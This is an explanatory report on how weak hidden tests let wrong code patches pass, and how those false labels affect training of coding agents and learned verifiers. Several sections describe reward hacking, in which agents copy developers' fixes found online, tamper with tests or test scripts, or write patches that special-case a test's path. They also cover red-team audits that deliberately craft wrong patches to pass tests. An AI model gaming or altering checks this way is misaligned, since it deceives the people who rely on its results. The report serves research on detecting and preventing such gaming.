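# How wrong patches that pass weak tests affect trained code verifiers and coding agents

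## How hidden tests label patches, and how a wrong patch passes

A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading a software repository, running commands and editing files. Given a description of a bug, it produces a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. Companies and research groups train these agents on thousands of bugs from open-source projects, and they need to know whether each patch fixed its bug. Reading every patch by hand would take too long, so they run a set of tests on each one automatically. A patch counts as a success if it passes all the tests and as a failure otherwise. These are called hidden tests because the agent doesn't see them while it works.

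The resulting pass or fail is the label used in training, whether or not it is correct. Tests cover only what their writers thought to check, so some wrong patches pass. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) confirmed errors in about a quarter of the passing patches that a fairly small model wrote for tasks from a well-known training collection. Unless someone catches them, such patches enter training as successes.

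### From a pull request to a training task

Many training tasks come from GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code. A user reports a problem by opening an issue, and a developer answers with a pull request, a proposed change that maintainers review and then merge. A careful pull request contains both the fix and new or changed tests that show it works. The benchmark SWE-bench built its tasks from these issues and pull requests, and training collections have mostly followed the same method. One such collection is SWE-Gym, a set of 2,438 Python tasks that Pan, Wang, Neubig and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*.

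*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes software that takes a merged pull request with a linked issue and splits the change into a fix patch and a test patch. The software then restores the repository to its state before the fix and packs it into a container, a sealed environment with everything the code needs to run. A script in the container runs the tests and returns pass or fail. The agent receives the old repository and a description of the problem, usually the text of the issue, but neither patch. The fix patch, which is the developers' own solution, is called the gold patch and serves as the reference when someone builds the task.

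The tests fall into two groups. A fail-to-pass test fails on the old code and passes once the gold patch is in place, so it stands for the bug. A pass-to-pass test passes both before and after, and it is there to catch a patch that repairs one thing and breaks another. SWE-bench runs at least one fail-to-pass test for each task and, where the project has them, several pass-to-pass tests, as Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) explain in *Are “Solved Issues” in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* The reward for a patch p is then

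R(p) = 1 if p passes every test in both groups, and R(p) = 0 otherwise.

There is no partial credit. A patch that fails one test out of forty gets the same 0 as an empty patch.

Before a task enters a collection, its builders check that the tests work at all. They run them on the old code, where the fail-to-pass tests must fail, and again with the gold patch applied, where everything must pass. In the Qwen Team's pipeline, an agent repairs a test script that does not meet these conditions and tries again. The check covers two states of the repository out of the very many that an agent might produce:

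| State of the repository | What the tests should return | Does the usual admission check run it? |
|---|---|---|
| Old code | Fail | Yes |
| Gold patch | Pass | Yes |
| A different correct patch | Pass | No |
| A wrong or incomplete patch | Fail | No |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the admission check shows that a patch can earn the reward, but not whether every correct patch earns it or whether wrong patches earn it too. Suppose an online shop charges the wrong shipping on orders above €100, and the hidden test tries only one order, for €120. A patch that corrects the total for exactly €120 and no other amount would pass. The admission check could not reveal this, because nobody has run the tests on such a patch. Finding out whether tests reject wrong patches requires some wrong patches, and a merged pull request does not include any.

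The developers who wrote the tests had little reason to add ones that would catch wrong patches. They wanted to confirm that an existing fix worked and would keep working after later changes. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *SWE-ABS*, a study of weak tests in SWE-bench, that tests from pull requests verify a fix but don't distinguish good fixes from bad ones. Human screening has not solved the problem. OpenAI hired 93 developers to screen SWE-bench, and the 500 tasks that remained became SWE-bench Verified. But according to Wang, Pradel and Liu, these developers were filtering out tests that were too specific or unrelated to the issue. A test with neither fault can still be too lenient.

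### A patch for pandas that ignores an argument

The SWE-Gym task pandas-dev/pandas-50796 shows how easily a wrong patch can pass. Its number is that of a pull request to pandas, a Python library for working with tables of data. The pull request almost certainly addresses issue 50795, the number just before it. pandas' release notes, *What's new in 2.0.0* (2023), list that issue as a bug in `to_dict`, the method that turns a table into a Python dictionary. The method left missing values as pandas' own marker, `NA`, instead of converting them to `None`, the usual Python value for missing data.

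The pandas method has an optional argument, `into`, that sets the type of dictionary it returns. The default is a plain `dict`. A programmer might instead choose an `OrderedDict`, which has extra methods for reordering entries, or a `defaultdict`, which fills in a value when a key is missing. Later code may depend on that choice. For example, it will crash if it tries to use the `OrderedDict` method for moving an entry to the end on a plain `dict`.

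Zhang and colleagues had a base model (a model before the training they wanted to study) attempt this task. One of its patches ignores `into` but passes every original test.

In *test_to_dict.py*, pandas' test file for `to_dict`, the test for issue 50795 builds a table with one column, which holds the number 1 and a missing value. It converts the table to six different layouts and compares each result with the expected one. All six calls leave `into` at its default, so a patch that ignores the argument can return exactly the same results as one that respects it.

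Older tests in the file do set `into`, but a patch with this mistake can still pass them. One runs the method with `dict`, `defaultdict` and `OrderedDict` in turn, then compares the contents of the result with the original data. Python treats an `OrderedDict` and a plain `dict` as equal if they hold the same keys and values, so this comparison cannot detect a wrong type. Another test turns the resulting dictionary back into a table before comparing it with the original, which discards the dictionary's type. A third requires an error when the caller passes something unsuitable, such as a list. A patch can pass that test by keeping the old check of the argument and then ignoring its value.

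So R(p) = 1 even though the patch breaks a documented feature. To confirm an error of this kind, Zhang and colleagues run what they call a counterexample, a script that gives the same output on the old code and the gold patch but a different output on the suspect patch. For `into`, the script could call `to_dict(into=OrderedDict)` and print the type of the result. The old code and the gold patch both return an `OrderedDict`, but the wrong patch does not, so it has broken something that worked before.

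The model produced six different passing patches for this task, and all six have the same label even though five are wrong.

### What the wrong patches get wrong

Yu and colleagues trace patches like these to two weaknesses in the tests. They call the first a coverage gap, where the tests miss code that the patch affects. Their example comes from the web framework Django, which hands a database password to another program through an environment variable. The variable has to be a string, and the issue calls for converting the password to one. The original test tries only passwords that are already strings, so twenty-five wrong patches that left out the conversion passed.

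The second weakness is a semantic blind spot, where the tests run the relevant code but accept behaviour that is only superficially right. The pandas tests look like an example. Several of them exercise `into`, and a tool that measures which lines the tests execute might show no problem, but the tests lack a single comparison of types.

To find out what sort of mistakes get through, Yu and colleagues wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified, which rejected about one in five of the patches from leading agents that had passed the original ones. They then sorted a sample of 100 rejected patches by type of error:

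- 46% had the wrong logic. The patch gives the right answer on the cases in the original tests and fails on others.
- 29% were incomplete fixes, which repair the main case and leave a related branch, or another place that calls the same code, as it was.
- 13% were type mismatches, such as a number or `None` where the code expects a string.
- 12% were boundary errors, for instance being off by one or mishandling an empty input.

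Three quarters of the sample therefore fall into the first two groups. Most false successes in this sample reflect a misunderstanding of the problem or solve only part of it, rather than being good patches with a minor flaw.

Some patches fit more than one group. The pandas patch could count as a type mismatch, because it returns the wrong type, or as wrong logic, because it discards an argument. Agreement between the people who sorted the errors, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The sample also contains only errors that the new tests caught, so the mix among the errors they missed is unknown.

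A rejection also doesn't prove that a patch is wrong, because a test tied to particular behaviour of the gold patch, the developers' fix, may reject a patch for being different. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), an audit of how researchers judge patches, reports that Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks before their main evaluation. They found new tests of this kind in 53 tasks and revised or removed them.

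### False passes, false fails and gaming

Zhang and colleagues count a patch as correct if it resolves the problem as the task describes it and breaks nothing that worked before. A false pass is a wrong or incomplete patch that passes the tests, and a false fail is a correct patch that fails them. Researchers usually call these false positives and false negatives, respectively.

The same construction process also produces false fails. The moto library imitates Amazon's cloud services so that programmers can test their code without the real ones. In the task getmoto/moto-4846, the issue is that moto raises no error when someone removes a permission that does not exist, although Amazon's service does. The hidden test passes only if the code raises that error with an exact message, which the issue text does not give. The base model failed all eight attempts. After Zhang and colleagues added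 a sentence to the task stating the message, it passed seven of eight. The admission check could not have caught the problem because the gold patch contained the developers' own wording.

It is sometimes unclear whether a patch that fails a hidden test is actually wrong. An issue in MONAI, a medical imaging library, reports that a function mishandles zero-dimensional arrays, but illustrates the cause with a plain integer. The hidden test also tries an integer, so a patch that fixes only the array case fails. Zhang and colleagues had two AI systems audit the tests, and the two never agreed on this one. The test rejects a correct patch if the issue is about arrays, but if the issue is about the underlying cause, the patch is incomplete and should fail. Both readings seem defensible, so no test could settle the question without a clearer task description.

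A false pass is different from cheating. An agent could write the pandas patch without bad intent, by overlooking an argument while trying to fix the bug. The Qwen Team distinguishes such passive errors, which come from gaps in the tests, from reward hacking, where the agent actively exploits a way around the task. It may look up the original pull request on the internet, find the fix in the repository's history, or alter the tests or the script that runs them.

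The Qwen Team classes reward hacking as a special case of the false positive, but some reward hacking produces a correct patch, as when an agent finds the developers' fix online and copies it. The passing label is then accurate for the patch but misleading about the attempt, because the agent did not work out the solution. In the team's review of attempts by one of its internal models, agents retrieved such material in 4.3% of cases, and 72% of those attempts passed, compared with 60% overall. Attempts that tampered with the test machinery passed 41% of the time. These are correlations, and agents may tamper more often on harder tasks.

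The two cases need different checks. Better tests can catch the patch that ignores `into`, but they will never catch a copied gold patch. To detect copying, someone has to examine the trajectory, the full record of the agent's commands and edits along with the final patch. The trajectory of an honest false pass may contain nothing suspicious.

### Two uses for one label

A training team can use the label that the tests give a patch in two ways. It can be a training target for a verifier, a model that reads a patch or a whole trajectory and scores how likely the attempt is to be right. It can also be a reward for the policy, the model that is learning to write patches. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded attempts more likely and unrewarded ones less likely. Pan and colleagues trained both agents and verifiers on SWE-Gym. Some authors, including the Qwen Team, call the tests themselves a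 verifier, which obscures a useful distinction, because tests apply fixed checks while a trained model generalises from examples.

A false pass can thus affect the policy directly or through a verifier. When the tests set the reward, the policy is rewarded for the wrong patch. Alternatively, the team trains a verifier on a large set of patches labelled by the tests, then uses its scores to choose among new patches or to reward the policy. If enough of the patches labelled as successes ignore an argument like `into`, the verifier may learn to score such patches highly, including in projects whose own tests would have rejected them.

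## Estimating how many pass labels in a training set are false

The harm that wrong patches can do in training depends partly on how many of them are labeled as passing. This number cannot be read from the pass rate. If a policy passes half its attempts, nearly all of those passes might be correct or most of them might be wrong, and the training logs would look the same. To estimate the number, a team has to sample accepted patches and check them for mistakes that the tests missed.

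Several groups audited public training collections in 2026, and their headline figures range from about 2% to 30%. The figures differ partly because some groups counted patches and others counted tasks. The policies that wrote the patches also differed, and the same tests can produce mostly correct labels for one policy and mostly false ones for another.

### One set of tests, three policies

Suppose that a set of hidden tests accepts every correct patch and 20% of wrong ones. The 20% is the false-pass rate, the share of wrong patches that the tests accept. For training, the more important number is the false share of passes, which is the share of accepted patches that are wrong. A policy that makes more mistakes gives the tests more chances to miss one, so its false share is higher. Here is the result for 100 patches from a weak, a middling and a strong policy:

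| Correct patches | Wrong patches | Wrong patches that pass | All passes | False share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 18 | 28 | 64% |
| 40 | 60 | 12 | 52 | 23% |
| 70 | 30 | 6 | 76 | 8% |

Nearly two in three of the weak policy's successes are false, against about one in thirteen for the strong policy. In general,

false share of passes = f(1 − c) / [f(1 − c) + ac],

where c is the share of patches that are correct, f is the false-pass rate and a is the share of correct patches that the tests accept. The table assumes that a is 1. If the tests also rejected half of the correct patches, the middling policy would have 12 wrong passes and only 20 correct ones, and its false share would rise from 23% to almost 38%. So false fails make the remaining passes less trustworthy, even if the tests are no more lenient towards wrong patches.

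An audit of one model's patches is therefore a poor guide to another's. A team that uses a stronger model's error rate will probably underestimate the errors in its own data. The false-pass rate can also change, because it depends on the mistakes a model makes. For example, tests might catch every crash but miss every value of the wrong type.

### Auditing the passes in SWE-Gym

Zhang and colleagues audited passing patches on 512 SWE-Gym tasks in four steps:

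1. They sampled patches from the model that they were going to train, Qwen3.5-9B, which attempted each task eight times.
2. They kept the patches that passed and removed duplicates. This left 1,854 patches on 432 tasks.
3. They looked for executed counterexamples. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol separately labelled each patch correct, incorrect or uncertain. The two models saw the task description, related code and the patch, but neither the gold patch nor the hidden tests. A model that labelled a patch incorrect also had to write a script to demonstrate the error, and the researchers ran the script on the old code, the gold patch and the suspect patch.
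4. Two of the researchers checked a random sample by hand, without seeing the models' verdicts.

A patch counted as a false pass only if both models labelled it incorrect and a script confirmed the error. By this rule, 484 patches (26.1%) were false passes. Both models labelled 36.6% correct, and the remaining 37.3% were undetermined. These include 172 patches that both models labelled incorrect but for which no script confirmed an error. For the rest of the undetermined patches, the two labels differed or at least one was uncertain.

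If the models' shared verdicts are right, at least 26% of the pass labels are false. The share would be 35% if just the 172 were counted as wrong, and 63% if every undetermined patch were. The estimate applies to a cleaned-up part of SWE-Gym, because Zhang and colleagues had already repaired or removed tasks whose tests they found to reject correct patches, and had left out tasks that the model always solved.

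They later drew 300 passing patches from two training runs on these tasks and found that 87 of them, or 29.0%, were false passes.

False passes were common on both easy and hard tasks. When Zhang and colleagues grouped tasks by how many of the eight attempts passed, the share of passes that were false stayed between 19% and 36%. If all tests were equally lenient, the formula above would predict a steep rise in this share on tasks that the policy rarely solves. The share probably didn't rise that way because some tests are stricter than others. When only one attempt in eight passes, the tests must be rejecting most of the wrong patches.

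The study's numbers give a rough estimate of the false-pass rate, which the study does not report. About half of the model's attempts at these tasks passed the tests, so out of every 100 attempts, about 50 failed and 50 passed, 13 of them falsely. If all the failing patches were wrong, the tests accepted 13 of 63 wrong patches, or about 21%. The true rate is higher if some of the undetermined patches are also wrong.

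### Three ways to look for false passes

The method that takes the least work is to run the accepted patches against a larger test suite. Once the extra tests exist, a computer can run them on any number of patches. Projects often have tests that a benchmark does not use. Wang, Pradel and Liu ran all the available tests on 877 passing patches for SWE-bench Verified. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, 68 of the patches failed.

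The same researchers also generated tests that compare each patch's behaviour with the gold patch's. These tests flagged 260 patches, 215 of which had passed all the developers' tests. But they did not flag 23 of the 68 patches that the developers' tests had rejected, so neither method could replace the other.

A suite written in advance covers only the mistakes its writers anticipated. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared such suites with tests written for one patch at a time. In the paper's system, an AI agent reads a passing patch, lists the requirements in the task description and writes tests for any that the patch seems to violate. The system keeps a test only if the gold patch passes it. A second agent then discards tests that require more than the description does.

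On three benchmarks, this patch-by-patch audit refuted 1,265 passing attempts. Yao and colleagues then strengthened the same benchmarks' tests with SWE-ABS, the method that Yu and colleagues had used on SWE-bench Verified. The stronger tests rejected only 9.9% of those 1,265 attempts. They also rejected about as many attempts that the audit had accepted, and nobody determined which method was right about those. The experiment therefore shows that the two methods overlap little, but not what share of all errors either one finds.

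Writing new tests to audit every patch is expensive. Because attempts at the same task often share a mistake, Yao and colleagues audited only a few random attempts per task and ran the resulting tests on all the others. This recovered 72.4% of the full audit's refutations at 15.4% of the cost, but the full audit supported only about half of the resulting rejections.

Searching for counterexamples one patch at a time, as Yao and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues do, can find errors that depend on how a particular patch works, but a failed search does not show that the patch is correct. DiffTGen, an older tool, found inputs that revealed errors in 39 of 79 suspect patches, and *Patch correctness in automated program repair* treats the other 40 as unresolved.

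A difference from the gold patch also doesn't prove that a patch is wrong. Wang, Pradel and Liu inspected 77 of the patches that their generated tests had flagged. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51.

The rule for accepting a counterexample also determines which errors an audit can find. Zhang and colleagues accept a counterexample only if the old code and the gold patch agree on it, so they can detect regressions, where a patch breaks something that used to work. They cannot detect incomplete fixes, because the old code and the gold patch disagree on any input that triggers the original bug. Incomplete fixes made up 29% of the sample of errors that Yu and colleagues sorted. Yao and colleagues can catch them because their rule requires only that the gold patch pass and the suspect patch fail.

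A third approach is to ask a model to write a wrong patch and see whether it passes the tests. This requires no patches from the policy, so a team can do it before training starts. If a wrong patch passes, the tests have a gap, but the team still doesn't know how often the policy would exploit it. If none passes, the tests may be strong, or the model may not be good enough at finding wrong patches that pass.

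### Tasks that accept at least one wrong patch

*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran such a search on 17,861 tasks from three training collections: R2E-Gym, SWE-rebench V2 and Scale-SWE. All the tasks had passed the usual admission check. An agent running on the model Qwen3.8-27B studied each task, then wrote patches of the kind a competent programmer might produce from the issue alone. For example, a patch might handle only the reported case, or define a missing name without implementing its behavior. The agent scored each patch with the same code that sets the reward in training.

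On 5,351 tasks (30.0%), a patch that the agent considered wrong earned the full reward. The share was 22% in SWE-rebench V2, 28% in R2E-Gym and 36% in Scale-SWE. These figures exclude another 307 tasks that had both lenient tests and a gold patch that did not fully fix the issue.

Some of the tests were very weak. In a task from the image library Pillow, the issue is that the function for inverting an image fails on black-and-white pictures. The one test that decides the reward calls the function but doesn't check the result, so a patch that returned the picture unchanged passed.

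Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, attacked 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For each task, Rajan gave Claude Sonnet 4 the issue, its fail-to-pass tests, and the first 30 lines of the gold patch. The model then proposed up to three patches meant to pass the tests without fixing the bug. At least one patch passed on 14 tasks, a rate of 28.6% as reported in the first version of the paper (June 2026).

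On three of the 14 tasks, however, the only patches that passed were the gold patch itself or trivial rewordings of it. The model had produced the right fix when asked for a wrong one. Rajan's revised version, from November, excludes these tasks and gives a rate of 22.4%, or 11 of 49. It also reports results for a stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, averaged over three runs:

| Attacker | Saw part of the gold patch? | Tasks accepting a patch that behaves differently from the gold patch | Tasks where the difference appears on an input stated in the issue |
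|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Yes | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Yes | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | No | 32.0% | 10.2% |

Every row uses the same tasks and tests, so such a rate means little without the attacker's name and the definition of a wrong patch. The last column uses the stricter definition, since a patch that differs from the gold patch only on other inputs may be a valid alternative.

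Rajan also attacked R2E-Gym, where Claude Sonnet 4 found passing patches for 4 of 16 tasks (25%). For two of the four, the model's description of every passing patch matches the developers' fix, so those patches may be correct. Rajan had not stored the full patches and could not rerun them, so the number of tasks with wrong passing patches is between 2 and 4.

### Wrong patches in published training data

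Rajan also audited patches that had already been used as training data. SWE-smith created tasks by planting bugs in working code, then fine-tuned an agent on 5,016 trajectories whose patches passed the tests. Rajan took 873 of these patches, all of which differed textually from the gold patch. For each task, a model wrote a script that called the changed code on several inputs.

Of the 873 patches, 530 behaved differently from the gold patch on at least one input. For 169 patches (19.4% of the 873), the difference appeared on an input that the issue describes. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed those 169 and judged 60 to be wrong (6.9% of the 873). Most of the others differed harmlessly, such as in the order of their results. One of the wrong patches removed a check that a login service was using an encrypted connection. Another contained a special case for the exact path used in the test.

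Similar audits found 5.4% of 485 patches wrong in R2E-Gym's published training data and 2.3% of 384 in Open-SWE-Traces, a set of trajectories from NVIDIA.

These shares are far below the 26.1% that Zhang and colleagues found in SWE-Gym, but the audits looked for largely different errors. Rajan's reviewers considered a patch only if it went wrong on an input that the issue describes, so they would usually miss a patch that fixed the bug but broke something unrelated. Zhang and colleagues counted only patches that broke something. The patches were also written by different policies for different tasks, and nobody has applied both rules to one set of patches.

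Comparing any of these shares with the 30.0% from Arctic-SWE would be a bigger mistake, because that figure is a share of tasks. Arctic-SWE counts a task if its tests accept a single wrong patch, however rarely a policy would write one. If a policy wrote a wrong patch that passed the tests once in every 100 attempts at each task, all of the tasks would count. But if half of the attempts passed, only 2% of the passes would be false.

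In Zhang and colleagues' data, 224 of the 432 tasks with a passing patch (52%) had at least one false pass, while 26% of the patches were false passes. The pandas task with five wrong patches out of six adds one to the count of tasks and five to the count of patches. The share of tasks with a false pass also tends to grow as people try more patches. For example, Claude Sonnet 5.5 beat 28 or 29 of Rajan's 49 tasks in each run, but beat 35 in at least one of the three runs.

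To estimate how many of its pass labels are false, a team needs to count the wrong patches from its own policy that pass the tests. Counting the tasks with weak tests helps it decide which tests to repair.

### How far to trust the audits

All of these audits rely on AI models to decide what counts as an error, and the models often disagree. In the SWE-Gym audit, Claude labelled 705 of the 1,854 patches incorrect and GPT labelled 1,088, with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.50. Zhang and colleagues therefore required both models to agree and a script to confirm the error, which left many patches undetermined.

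Rajan had a second model review the 169 suspect patches from SWE-smith. It agreed on 56 of the 60 patches the first model had judged wrong, and judged 32 others wrong. The share of wrong patches is 6.4% if we count only those both models judged wrong, and 10.5% if we count those either model judged wrong. Both reviewers were Claude models, so they may make the same mistakes, and no person labelled the patches.

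In the human check of the SWE-Gym audit, two researchers reviewed 15 of the false passes. One judged 10 of the patches wrong, and the other judged 12 wrong. If the same proportions held for all 484 false passes, the confirmed false share would fall from 26% to between 17% and 21%. But the sample is small, and one changed verdict would move the proportion judged wrong by almost seven points. The researchers also checked 15 patches that both models had labelled correct, and each judged one of them wrong.

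More reviewers would not settle every case. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* describes a study in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five developers judging each patch. All five agreed on 118 patches, or 62%.

No human checked Arctic-SWE's count, which relies on the agent's own records of which patches it ran and why they were wrong. When Liu and colleagues later asked the same model to strengthen the 5,351 test suites, it judged that 281 of them were not weak after all. But the agent may also have missed wrong patches that would have passed on other tasks, so Liu and colleagues describe their figure as a lower bound.

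Mistakes in new tests can also make an audit that uses them wrong. Rajan had a model write tests to block the wrong patches on SWE-bench Verified and ran each test on the gold patch. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the gold patch. One required Django's HTML-escaping function to do the opposite of what it is meant to do. An auditor who used tests like these would count correct patches as false passes.

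A test that passes on the gold patch can still be too weak, because it may also accept the wrong patch. In the runs where Rajan discarded tests that failed on the gold patch, a model judge classified many of the remaining tests as able to block a particular wrong patch. Running the tests settled 42 of those verdicts, and the wrong patch passed in 16 of them. In an earlier run without the gold-patch check, the judge marked 7 of 8 tasks as repaired, but execution confirmed only one.

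Some collections of labelled patches cannot be used to check an audit, because their labels come from the tests being audited. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) provides 82,579 patches for evaluating test suites and labels them by running each task's official tests. Any false passes are therefore among its 27,749 "correct" patches, and a new test that correctly rejected one of them would appear to be wrong.

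Comparisons with the gold patch are also limited because the gold patch may itself be wrong. Liu and colleagues' agent judged that the gold patch failed to fix the issue, or fixed only part of it, on 926 of the 17,861 tasks. A policy's patch with the same omission would behave like the gold patch, so no counterexample based on a difference between them could expose it. Counterexamples also miss errors that a script cannot reproduce. For example, Zhang and colleagues ran theirs without network access, so a patch that failed only when communicating with a live service would not have counted as a false pass.

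## Training a verifier on pass/fail labels and checking what it accepts

A team that has run hidden tests on thousands of attempts can use the results to train a verifier. Hidden tests need a working container, and someone has to write them for each bug. A verifier needs neither, so a team can also use it on bugs that have no tests. But its training labels come from the test results, which include false passes, where a wrong patch passed the tests.

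### From test results to a score

Pan and colleagues set the pattern for coding agents in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*. Their recipe has four steps:

1. Agents attempt many tasks, and the team saves every trajectory.
2. The team runs the hidden tests on each final patch. An attempt that passes gets the label YES, and one that fails gets NO.
3. The team fine-tunes a language model to read the task, the trajectory and the patch, and to answer YES or NO.
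4. To score a new attempt, the team reads off the probabilities that the model gives to the two answers.

The score is

r = P(YES) / [P(YES) + P(NO)].

Dividing by the combined probability of YES and NO excludes the probability the model gives to other words. If YES has a probability of 0.6 and NO has 0.2, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75.

Pan and colleagues trained a verifier on 2,636 trajectories, half of them successes. Of the successes, 443 came from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 875 from the researchers' own agent. When the verifier chose among eight attempts by that agent at each task in SWE-bench Verified, the chosen attempts solved 27% of the tasks. A verifier trained only on attempts by GPT-4o and Claude levelled off at around 22%, perhaps because its training data included none of the agent's own mistakes.

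When most attempts fail, training on an even split between successes and failures makes the verifier's scores higher than the actual chances of passing. Suppose one attempt in five passes, and the team discards failures at random until the two groups are the same size. It keeps a quarter of the failures, so the odds of a pass are four times higher in the training set than in the original data. An attempt with a 20% chance of passing then gets a score of 0.5. The order of the scores doesn't change, because every attempt's odds grow by the same factor.

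In *SWE-CRITIX* (2026), Hu and Chong trained a 30-billion-parameter verifier on a much larger set of about 119,000 attempts from CoderForge-Preview. This public collection contains 258,000 attempts by one model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, at tasks from R2E-Gym, SWE-rebench and SWE-smith. About 155,000 of them passed. Hu and Chong dropped attempts that were very long or contained no patch, then set aside all the attempts at a fifth of the issues for testing.

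The verifier was trained in two stages. First, GPT-5.5 compared a successful and a failed attempt at the same issue and explained why each succeeded or failed. The verifier learned to imitate such explanations, each ending in YES or NO, on 10,390 attempts. If the attempt labeled successful was a wrong patch that passed the tests, GPT-5.5's explanation treated that patch as correct.

The second stage used reinforcement learning on the other 91% of the training data, which had test results but no explanations. The verifier wrote its own reasoning and an answer. It earned +1 if the answer matched the test result and −1 otherwise. One pass through the data took about 533 hours on 128 Huawei chips.

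### What the loss teaches

Suppose the training data contain many attempts that look alike to the verifier, and a share q of them passed the tests. The verifier has to give all of them the same score, r. Training adjusts r to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which penalises confident wrong answers most:

L(r) = −q log r − (1 − q) log(1 − r).

The slope of this curve is −q/r + (1 − q)/(1 − r), which is zero only at r = q. The loss is therefore lowest when the score equals P(pass | patch), the probability that the hidden tests accept a patch like this one. (For a verifier that also reads the trajectory, "patch" stands for everything it reads.) The loss does not depend on whether the patch is correct. A larger model, or more data of the same kind, brings the score closer to P(pass | patch) but not necessarily to P(correct | patch).

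The reward in SWE-Critix has the same effect. If an attempt passes with probability p, answering YES earns 2p − 1 on average and answering NO earns 1 − 2p, so the best policy is to answer YES whenever p is above one half.

How much this matters depends on the errors that the tests make. Let f be the false-pass rate, as before, and let b be the false-fail rate, the share of correct patches that the tests reject. If both rates are the same for every kind of patch, then

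P(pass | patch) = (1 − b) × P(correct | patch) + f × [1 − P(correct | patch)]

= f + (1 − f − b) × P(correct | patch).

With f = 0.2 and b = 0.1, a patch that is certainly wrong gets a score of 0.2 and one that is certainly right gets 0.9. Scores in between rise linearly with the probability that the patch is right. The scores are inaccurate, but they rank patches correctly as long as f + b is below 1. At exactly 1, every patch gets the same score, and above 1 the order reverses. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on errors in automatic rewards, derives the same factor, 1 − f − b, for reinforcement learning, also assuming that errors depend only on whether an answer is correct.

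A verifier that only ranks patches could therefore still rank them well despite many false passes of this kind, but one that accepts or rejects patches is affected more. With the same error rates, P(pass | patch) reaches one half when P(correct | patch) is only 0.43, so we would expect a verifier trained with SWE-Critix's reward to accept some patches that are more likely wrong than right. A team that knew f and b could correct for this during training, as a later section explains.

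### When the tests miss one kind of mistake every time

In practice, the false-pass rate differs between kinds of patches. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a study of weak tests for short programs, points out that a wrong program that passes a set of weak tests passes them on every attempt. This is a persistent error, whereas a random error would mislabel the program only on some attempts. With enough examples, random errors shift the scores of all patches in the predictable way just described, but more examples of a persistent error raise the verifier's score for the wrong patch.

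A patch can be a complete fix, which solves the whole problem, an incomplete fix, which repairs the case in the issue but leaves a related branch broken, or a failed attempt, which repairs nothing. Suppose the tests always accept complete fixes, always reject failed attempts, and accept the incomplete fix in every task. Then P(pass | patch) is 1 for both complete and incomplete fixes. The best possible verifier trained on these pass/fail labels gives both a score of 1, so its scores cannot distinguish them.

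The average error rates don't show this. If incomplete fixes make up a fifth of the wrong patches, then f = 0.2 and b = 0, and the formula gives a patch that is certainly wrong a score of 0.2. No wrong patch actually gets that score, because incomplete fixes score 1 and failed attempts score 0. If the tests also reject a tenth of the complete fixes, perhaps over the wording of an error message, complete fixes score 0.9 and rank below incomplete ones, which still score 1.

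Now suppose the tests catch the incomplete fix in 60% of tasks and accept it in the other 40%. If a verifier can identify incomplete fixes but not which tasks have the better tests, its best score for such fixes is 0.4, the rate at which they pass.

| Kind of patch | Tests never catch incomplete fixes | Tests in 60% of tasks catch them, and the verifier can't tell which | Tests in 60% of tasks catch them, and the verifier recognises a task where they don't |
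|---|---|---|---|
| Complete fix | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Incomplete fix | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Failed attempt | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle column, pooling the tasks has partly corrected the labels. The verifier gives an incomplete fix a lower score even in a task whose own tests would accept it, so it can be more accurate than some of the tests it learned from. This might help it reject the pandas patch that ignored `into`. The pandas tests never compared the type of the dictionary, but tests in other projects may well check what type a function returns. A verifier trained on all of them could learn to give lower scores to patches that ignore an argument.

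This works only if the tests for enough other tasks catch the mistake. If just 30% of tasks had such tests, the verifier would score the incomplete fix 0.7 and, with an acceptance threshold of 0.5, accept it.

For pooling to help, the verifier must also be unable to identify where the tests are weak. Trajectories contain many file paths and project names, and nearly a third of SWE-Gym's tasks come from pandas. A verifier could plausibly learn which kinds of wrong patches pass the pandas tests, and score them high in pandas but low elsewhere. Nobody appears to have measured how much pooling helps in practice.

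### What trained verifiers rely on

The derivation describes the best possible verifier. A real verifier is trained on limited data and may learn to rely on anything in the input that tends to accompany a pass, including the agent's own claims about its work.

In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) looked for this by training a 14-billion-parameter model with the SWE-Gym recipe, then retraining it with parts of the input removed. Each version chose among 26 attempts at each task in SWE-bench Verified. Picking a correct attempt whenever one existed would have solved 64.4% of the tasks.

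| What the verifier reads | Accuracy at predicting test results | Tasks solved by its choices |
|---|---|---|
| Patch and full trajectory | 71.8% | 42.8% |
| Trajectory without the agent's stated reasoning | 68.8% | 41.4% |
| Patch only | 68.0% | 37.6% |

Whether a patch is correct depends on the patch and the code around it, not on how the agent wrote it. The drop from 42.8% to 37.6% therefore means that the verifier relied substantially on other parts of the trajectory. Jain and colleagues conclude that it relies heavily on the agent's stated reasoning. They also examined a wrong attempt that the verifier had accepted, on a task from the mathematics library SymPy. They measured attention, the weight the model places on each part of its input when producing an answer. The two passages with the most attention were summaries in which the agent wrote that the fix worked, the edge cases were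 covered and older code would still run.

The table supports a weaker conclusion, at least for choosing patches. Removing the stated reasoning lowered the score by only 1.4 points, or about seven tasks out of 500. Most of the drop came from also removing the commands and their output, which can contain real evidence, such as the result of a test the agent wrote and ran. High attention to a passage also doesn't prove that it changed the answer.

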